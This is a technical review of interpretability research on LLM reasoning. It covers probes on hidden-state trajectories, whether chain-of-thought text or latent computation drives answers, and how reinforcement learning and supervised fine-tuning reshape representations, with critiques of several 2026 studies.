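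Answers to classification questions can be partly predicted from the first hidden states of a trajectory. Anderson trained a network to predict a trajectory's last hidden state from its first two, then decoded the answer from the prediction. On legal questions, the decoded answer matched the one the model went on to write 63.6% of the time, about ten percentage points more than the baselines. The wording of a case may suggest a category before any reasoning begins, so this finding doesn't show that a model can anticipate the result of a long calculation.

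*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) cites an experiment with reasoning models in which hidden states revealed whether an intermediate answer was correct before the model had finished writing it. Stopping the model at that point reduced accuracy little or not at all. In Wang's own tests on grade-school mathematics problems, a readout taken at the end of the prompt or soon after had an AUROC of 0.70, which is well above chance but far too low to suggest that the answer was already settled.

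An answer that can be read from the hidden states partway through the reasoning can be a first guess that the model later revises. Researchers can test whether the remaining text matters by cutting off the chain of thought and asking the model to answer immediately. If the model gives its final answer after 30% of the text, the rest wasn't needed to reach it, although it may have served as a check.

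### Hidden paths, written text or more computation

These findings bear on a dispute about why a chain of thought improves an answer. Wang distinguishes three views: reasoning may consist mainly of the trajectory of hidden states, which the text only partly records; it may depend on the text's content; or the improvement may come from additional serial computation, whatever form that takes.

The best evidence that written reasoning helps only by giving the model more computation comes from filler tokens. On some tasks, replacing the intermediate steps with meaningless strings preserves much of the benefit, so the words can't be essential on those tasks. But extra computation alone doesn't explain why changing particular hidden states has specific effects on the answer.

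The case that written reasoning helps produce a model's answer is strongest when the task requires the text, for example when a separate program executes the written steps. In other tasks, models often give explanations that leave out what influenced them. These omissions are evidence against treating the text as a complete report, but an incomplete text can still help produce the answer.

The evidence for hidden paths includes experiments in which researchers improved reasoning by altering a few internal features, without prompting the model for a chain of thought. The trajectory studies add less evidence because they mostly report associations, and we would expect the same associations in each study if the text determined the path.

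The prompt and the written tokens determine every hidden state of a given model, so observing trajectories can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the hidden-state trajectory. An experiment has to change one while holding the relevant part of the other fixed, then compare the effect with that of an equally large irrelevant change and that of extra computation alone.

Wang ran such comparisons on three models, giving each approach the same computing budget. The margin is the difference in accuracy between the best and second-best approaches.

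| Task | Best approach | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum (grade-school mathematics) | Changing hidden states | 1.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine documents) | Written reasoning | 2.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | More computation | 3.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | No clear winner | 0.6 |

On GSM8K-Platinum, removing the hidden-state subspace that seemed to carry the intermediate result lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a comparable but irrelevant deletion did. Keeping that subspace and corrupting the text was 4.9 points better than keeping the text and removing the subspace. On HotpotQA, where the set-up made the written plan part of the task, keeping the text was better by 1.9 points.

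The evidence suggests that the three approaches suit different tasks, rather than that any one should take general priority. Wang nevertheless concludes that researchers should treat hidden-state paths as the default object of study. The interventions on GSM8K-Platinum support a causal role for hidden states on that task, but hidden states did best on only one of the four tasks, and the margins are small. Four matching synthetic tasks gave the same pattern, with each approach doing best on one task and a split result on the fourth. The HotpotQA result also follows partly from requiring the written plan.

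The transformer architecture makes it likely that reasoning is divided between hidden states and written text. Hidden states can carry alternatives and partial results that never appear in the text. But only written tokens can return a result from the top layers to the bottom ones, so a long enough chain of dependent steps also needs the text. State-space models have the same restriction, and their fixed-size recurrent state also limits how much information they can retain from earlier tokens. They may therefore depend more on writing down intermediate results, but the trajectory studies described here tested only transformers.

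## What reasoning training changes in the representations

If two models have the same architecture and the same starting weights, any difference between them comes from training. Comparing such pairs shows what changes inside a model when it learns to reason at length. The pairs also give a baseline for comparisons between architectures. If further training alone can shift a measure as much as switching from a transformer to a state-space model does, the gap between those two architectures could come from training too.

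Comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent is also more direct than comparing independently trained models, because the two start with the same weights and therefore the same coordinates. Researchers can check how far each coordinate has drifted during fine-tuning.

### Which model came from which

The two main methods of reasoning training in this literature are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce given solutions, which is a form of distillation when a stronger model wrote them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training raises the probability of those that a checker marks as correct.

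The Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters are popular for such comparisons because so many variants exist. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, used seven of them:

| Model | Parent | Added training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | – | General pretraining |
| Math | Base | More pretraining, on mathematics |
| Instruct | Base | Instruction tuning |
| Math-Instruct | Math | Instruction tuning |
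| R1-Distill | Math | Supervised, on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 |
| OpenR1 | Math-Instruct | Supervised, on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 |
| SimpleRL | Math | Reinforcement learning |

None of the three reasoning models was trained directly from Base, so comparing R1-Distill with Base or Instruct mixes the effect of learning from DeepSeek-R1 with the effect of extra mathematics training.

The same problem affects a finding by Skean and colleagues, who reported higher prompt entropy in Qwen2.5-Math than in Qwen2.5. They took this as a sign that training on chains of thought helps a model retain more context. But Qwen2.5-Math was also trained on a large additional collection of mathematical text, and exposure to the notation might be enough to spread its token vectors over more directions. Comparing Qwen2.5-Math with R1-Distill would hold the mathematical pretraining fixed.

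### Before the model starts writing

Zhang and colleagues measured how well a probe can predict the correct answer from the last prompt token at the final layer, before the model writes anything, and compared this with the accuracy of the model's written answers. Their tasks were logic-grid puzzles, chains of 3 to 25 syllogisms, competition mathematics, and factual questions that need little reasoning. The table gives the largest gain over Base among the other six models, in percentage points. Each range covers several versions of the task.

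| Task | Probe accuracy in Base | Largest gain, probe | Largest gain, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic grids | 37–81% | 1.6–5.3 | 12.8–33.2 |
| Syllogisms | 89–100% | 0–3.6 | 11.2–20.0 |
| Mathematics | 61–65% | 10.8–12.1 | 49.1–54.3 |
| Factual questions | 60–61% | 2.4–4.2 | 10.8–32.2 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the probe gains as under 5 points at nearly every training stage. Gains on mathematics were clearly larger, but they may come from the extra pretraining, because the table compares every model with Base. The three Llama 3.1 8B variants avoid this problem because they were all trained directly from the base model. Their largest probe gains on mathematics were only 1.9 and 4.2 points, while written answers improved by 46 and 57 points.

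However, the gains in written accuracy overstate the improvement in reasoning. On the two-choice version of the mathematics task, one Qwen model beat Base by 54.25 points, so Base can't have scored above 45.75%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Base must often have failed to give an answer in the required form, and later training partly taught the model to use that form.

The probe also does more than read the hidden state. Besides a linear classifier, it trains new marker tokens and a small, low-rank change to the model's input embeddings, so it can influence what the frozen layers compute. Zhang and colleagues offer a bound to show that the probe couldn't learn the tasks by itself:

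$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] \le \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\cdot\frac{P}{N}}$$

$P$ is the probe's capacity in bits and $N$ is the number of training examples. For the puzzles, $N$ is 20,000, so the bound falls below 100% only if $P$ is less than about 14,400 bits. The classifier and the low-rank change contain over 21,000 numbers, so even at one bit per number, $P$ is too large for the bound to rule anything out.

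Their other control, which runs the same probe on a network with random weights, is more useful. On most tasks, this probe did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. On the four-option syllogism task, however, it reached 55% and 57% on the two easier levels, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the apparent knowledge on that task must therefore come from surface cues.

### While the model writes

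Zhang and colleagues then added increasing amounts of each model's written reasoning to the prompt, up to 5,120 tokens, and probed again. Probe accuracy hardly changed on the factual questions. It rose on the logic grids and mathematics, most of all in OpenR1 and R1-Distill. On the syllogisms, where the probe was almost perfect at the start, accuracy tended to fall with more reasoning, again most of all in those two models.

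Before the model wrote its reasoning, the probe's confidence in the correct answer barely predicted whether the model would get the question right, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.61. After the reasoning, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.95. The study has no text-only baseline, so part of this increase may come from answers already stated in the text.

To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model processing it, Zhang and colleagues gave Instruct reasoning written by Base, by Instruct itself and by R1-Distill. Probe accuracy depended mostly on which model had written the text. Even Base's hidden states improved when it was given solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Rows of dots, repeated copies of the prompt, and reasoning about an unrelated problem didn't help, so extra tokens alone weren't enough for these models.

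This is good evidence that the untrained models can follow better reasoning when they are given it, but it doesn't show that training left the hidden states unchanged. R1-Distill writes different text from Base, so its hidden states or output matrix must differ too. A probe for the final answer might miss a change that makes the model stop and check its work.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

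Rahman, Gurugubelli and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim, in *Probing the Origins of Reasoning Performance*, that reinforcement learning "fundamentally restructures" how models represent problems. They trained linear probes at every layer to predict whether a model's answer to a synthetic mathematics question was correct. The probes tended to be more accurate in models trained by reinforcement learning than in supervised ones.

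This result may not conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues, whose probes did better in the distilled models than in SimpleRL, because the two studies probe for different things. Zhang and colleagues predict the correct answer, while Rahman and colleagues predict whether the model will be right, so the labels in the Rahman study change from model to model. If one model makes occasional errors on any question and another fails only on the longest ones, a probe could predict the second model's errors from question length, even if that model's representations are no better. Rahman and colleagues balanced the right and wrong answers in their probe data, but this doesn't remove the difference between models. Having both models read the same correct and incorrect solutions would remove it.

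Their second experiment replaced a layer's output with its average value and measured how much worse the model performed. In the model trained by reinforcement learning, layers mattered more the deeper they were, while in the supervised model importance was spread evenly across layers. Both were DeepSeek-Math models, and reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so the experiment compares supervised training alone with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

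*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) suggests, by contrast, that further training does not change which layers matter most for math. The study removed layers from a base model and three versions with different further training, then measured accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. A few layers were critical in all four models, and removing them lowered accuracy by up to 80%. No layer was especially important for factual recall in any of the models.

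The results might differ because the ablation methods do. Removing a layer also removes whatever it adds to every input, while replacing its output with an average keeps that constant part. Training could leave the critical layers in place and still make the input-specific work of the upper layers more important. Running both ablations on the same models would settle this. The evidence so far does not establish the claimed fundamental restructuring.

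Reinforcement learning may not need to change many layers. *Is One Layer Enough?*, a 2026 paper unrelated to the tabular-data study of the same name, reports that training a single transformer layer with reinforcement learning can match training all of them. Ordinary training may still change much more than is necessary.

### Embedding models with a reasoning model as their starting point

If reasoning training improved how a model represents meaning in general, a reasoning model should also be a better starting point for an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors for search and clustering. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying the same embedding training to base models and their reasoning-trained versions.

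In four pairs of models that differed by reinforcement learning, the gaps on three benchmarks ranged from −0.26 to +0.67 points. The gaps were small and went in both directions, but a few were many times the variation between random seeds, so Chan and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the results statistically identical. In a pair that differed by supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B scored 12.0 points lower than its base model on a multilingual benchmark and 1.0 and 0.7 points higher on the other two. That loss is consistent with *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), which describes how supervised fine-tuning often makes models forget general abilities, while reinforcement learning often improves reasoning outside the subject used for training.

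To see what had changed inside, Chan and colleagues compared hidden states at three levels:

- Coordinates: whether each coordinate still corresponds to the same coordinate in the other model.
- Geometry: whether the inputs have the same overall arrangement, measured by CKA, and the same nearest neighbours.
- Function: whether a linear probe trained on one model works on the other without retraining.

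For the coordinates, they found the rotation $O$ that best maps one model's hidden states onto the other's, then measured how concentrated each of its rows is:

$$H_{\text{inv}} = 1 + \frac{1}{d\log d}\sum_{i,j} O_{ij}^2 \log O_{ij}^2$$

This measure is 1 if every coordinate maps to exactly one other, and 0 if every coordinate spreads evenly over all of them. Neighbour overlap here is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either model's list, not by $k$. The main comparison used models with 1.5 billion parameters.

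| Pair | Coordinate match | Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised: Qwen2.5-Math and R1-Distill | 0.108 | 0.068 |
| The same pair after embedding training | 0.142 | 0.068 |
| Reinforcement: R1-Distill and ProRL | 0.161 | 0.484 |
| The same pair after embedding training | 0.863 | 0.474 |

An overlap of 0.484 means that about 6.5 of 10 neighbours are the same, and 0.068 means about 1.3. CKA also stayed high after reinforcement learning and dropped after supervised training. A probe for news topics transferred better between the reinforcement learning pair than between the supervised pair. Chan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the global geometry and the linear readout but reorganizes local neighbourhoods, and that long training also shifts the coordinates.

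The paper describes the coordinate map for ProRL, which was trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, as nearly a one-to-one matching. Its score of 0.161 on the mathematics data contradicts this. A random rotation at this width (1,536) would score about 0.10, so the coordinates had mixed almost as thoroughly on these data as in the supervised pair. The ProRL pair scored 0.834 on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many subjects. The other six reinforcement pairs scored 0.44 to 0.99 on the mathematics data and at least 0.96 on MMLU-Pro. Mixing therefore depends on the text as well as the training.

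One reason may be that the main comparison used only 32 solutions to hard mathematics problems. These contain many tokens but cover a narrow range of text, so the representations probably vary very little along some directions. The best rotation is poorly determined along those directions, so small differences between the models could change it greatly.

Chan and colleagues also call the effect of reinforcement learning nearly isometric, meaning that it nearly preserves distances. Some distances must have changed, because the neighbours did. High CKA despite the changed neighbours suggests that the high-variance directions, which dominate CKA, stayed in place while smaller ones moved. The only evidence that the linear readout survived comes from sorting news by topic, and a readout for intermediate results might not have survived as well.

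Chan and colleagues call the local changes irreversible, meaning only that one round of embedding training didn't undo them. That training may also have created new differences. They trained each embedding model with three random seeds, so the overlap between models trained from the same starting model with different seeds would be a natural baseline.

The comparison between the two training methods isn't fully controlled either, because the supervised pair starts from a model with no reasoning training, while the reinforcement pair starts from R1-Distill, which had already learned to write long solutions. The first round of reasoning training might change the representations most, whichever method it uses. Still, the supervised result is a warning for comparisons between architectures, because it shows that two models with the same design and ancestor can share barely one neighbour in ten.

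### A hyperbolic probe on a reasoning model

Training can also change which kind of probe works. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares ordinary Euclidean probes with hyperbolic ones. A hyperbolic probe maps each hidden state to a point inside a ball and measures distance in a way that grows rapidly toward the edge. In the standard version,

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

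A point 0.9 of the way to the edge is 2.9 units from the centre, and a point 0.99 of the way is 5.3 units away. This leaves room near the edge for the many end points of a branching tree, which would crowd together in ordinary space.

*What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason* uses probes to study DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes map hidden states to five dimensions and predict how many reasoning steps separate two points in a logic problem. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and true distances at the last layer.

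| Model | Euclidean probe | Hyperbolic probe |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 0.488 | 0.967 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.955 | 0.967 |

In R1-Distill, the Euclidean probe scored about 0.97 up to layer 21, then 0.842 at layer 23 and 0.906 at layer 25 before the final drop. Both models are 28-layer Qwen transformers of the same width, so they differ in training, although the paper's abstract describes the advantage of hyperbolic probes as "conditional on model architecture". Reasoning training isn't the only difference, because R1-Distill, unlike Qwen2.5-Instruct, descends from Qwen2.5-Math.

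Tree structure is an unlikely explanation, because the problems are straight chains of one to five steps, and a chain fits on a line, which both kinds of space contain. The paper attributes the failure to compression, since the participation ratio in R1-Distill falls from 45.5 at layer 25 to 25.8 at the last layer, compared with 43.1 in Qwen2.5-Instruct. However, 25 dimensions are more than enough to represent a chain.

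The lengths of the hidden states may matter more. Between those two layers of R1-Distill, the average length fell by 41% while the variance in length tripled. Differences in length directly affect the distances a Euclidean probe computes, whereas a hyperbolic probe must fit every point inside the ball. Scaling all hidden states to the same length before fitting the Euclidean probe would test this.

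In a separate test at the same layer, the hyperbolic probe scored 0.871 on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" but only 0.468 on the last token. Both models also ran at reduced, 4-bit precision, which can distort hidden states. The result is a reason to try more than one probe before concluding that a layer has lost information, but it is only weak evidence that reasoning has a hyperbolic shape. The participation ratios are more useful for comparisons between architectures because they differ by 67% between two models of identical design.

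### Does training change the path more than the starting point?

Most of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning draws on reasoning skills the base model already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* splits the gap between a base model and its reasoning version into reasoning skills and knowing when to use them, then adds both to the base model. Across nine pairs, the rebuilt models recovered about 76% of the gap where the training was reinforcement learning, but only 11% where it was supervised. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues found that successive steps of a mathematical solution already occupy separate regions of the hidden-state space in base models. Reasoning training mainly made the hidden states move sooner toward the region where a solution ends.

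Reinforcement learning and supervised training seem to alter the reasoning path in different ways. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning concentrates reasoning in a few steps, while supervised training spreads it over many. Gjølbye and colleagues also found that length-corrected trajectories differed between reasoning models and their counterparts, but the difference was clear only in programming.

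How much supervised training appears to change the starting representation depends on the measure. Two of these studies examine R1-Distill models that have the same kind of parent but differ in size. Zhang and colleagues found only modest gains in how well a probe could read the answer at the end of the prompt, while Chan and colleagues found that few of the hidden states' neighbours stayed the same. Both can be true, because training can thoroughly rearrange a model's hidden states without making the answer much easier to read from them before the model starts writing.

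To locate the change more precisely, a researcher could give a base model and its reinforcement-trained version the same half-finished solution, find the tokens where their predictions diverge, and copy hidden states from one model into the other at those tokens. Such copying is normally impossible between two models, but Qwen2.5-1.5B and its SimpleRL version have a coordinate match of 0.95 even on hard mathematics. If copying a state at one layer made the base model go back and check a step, that layer would contain at least part of what the training had changed.
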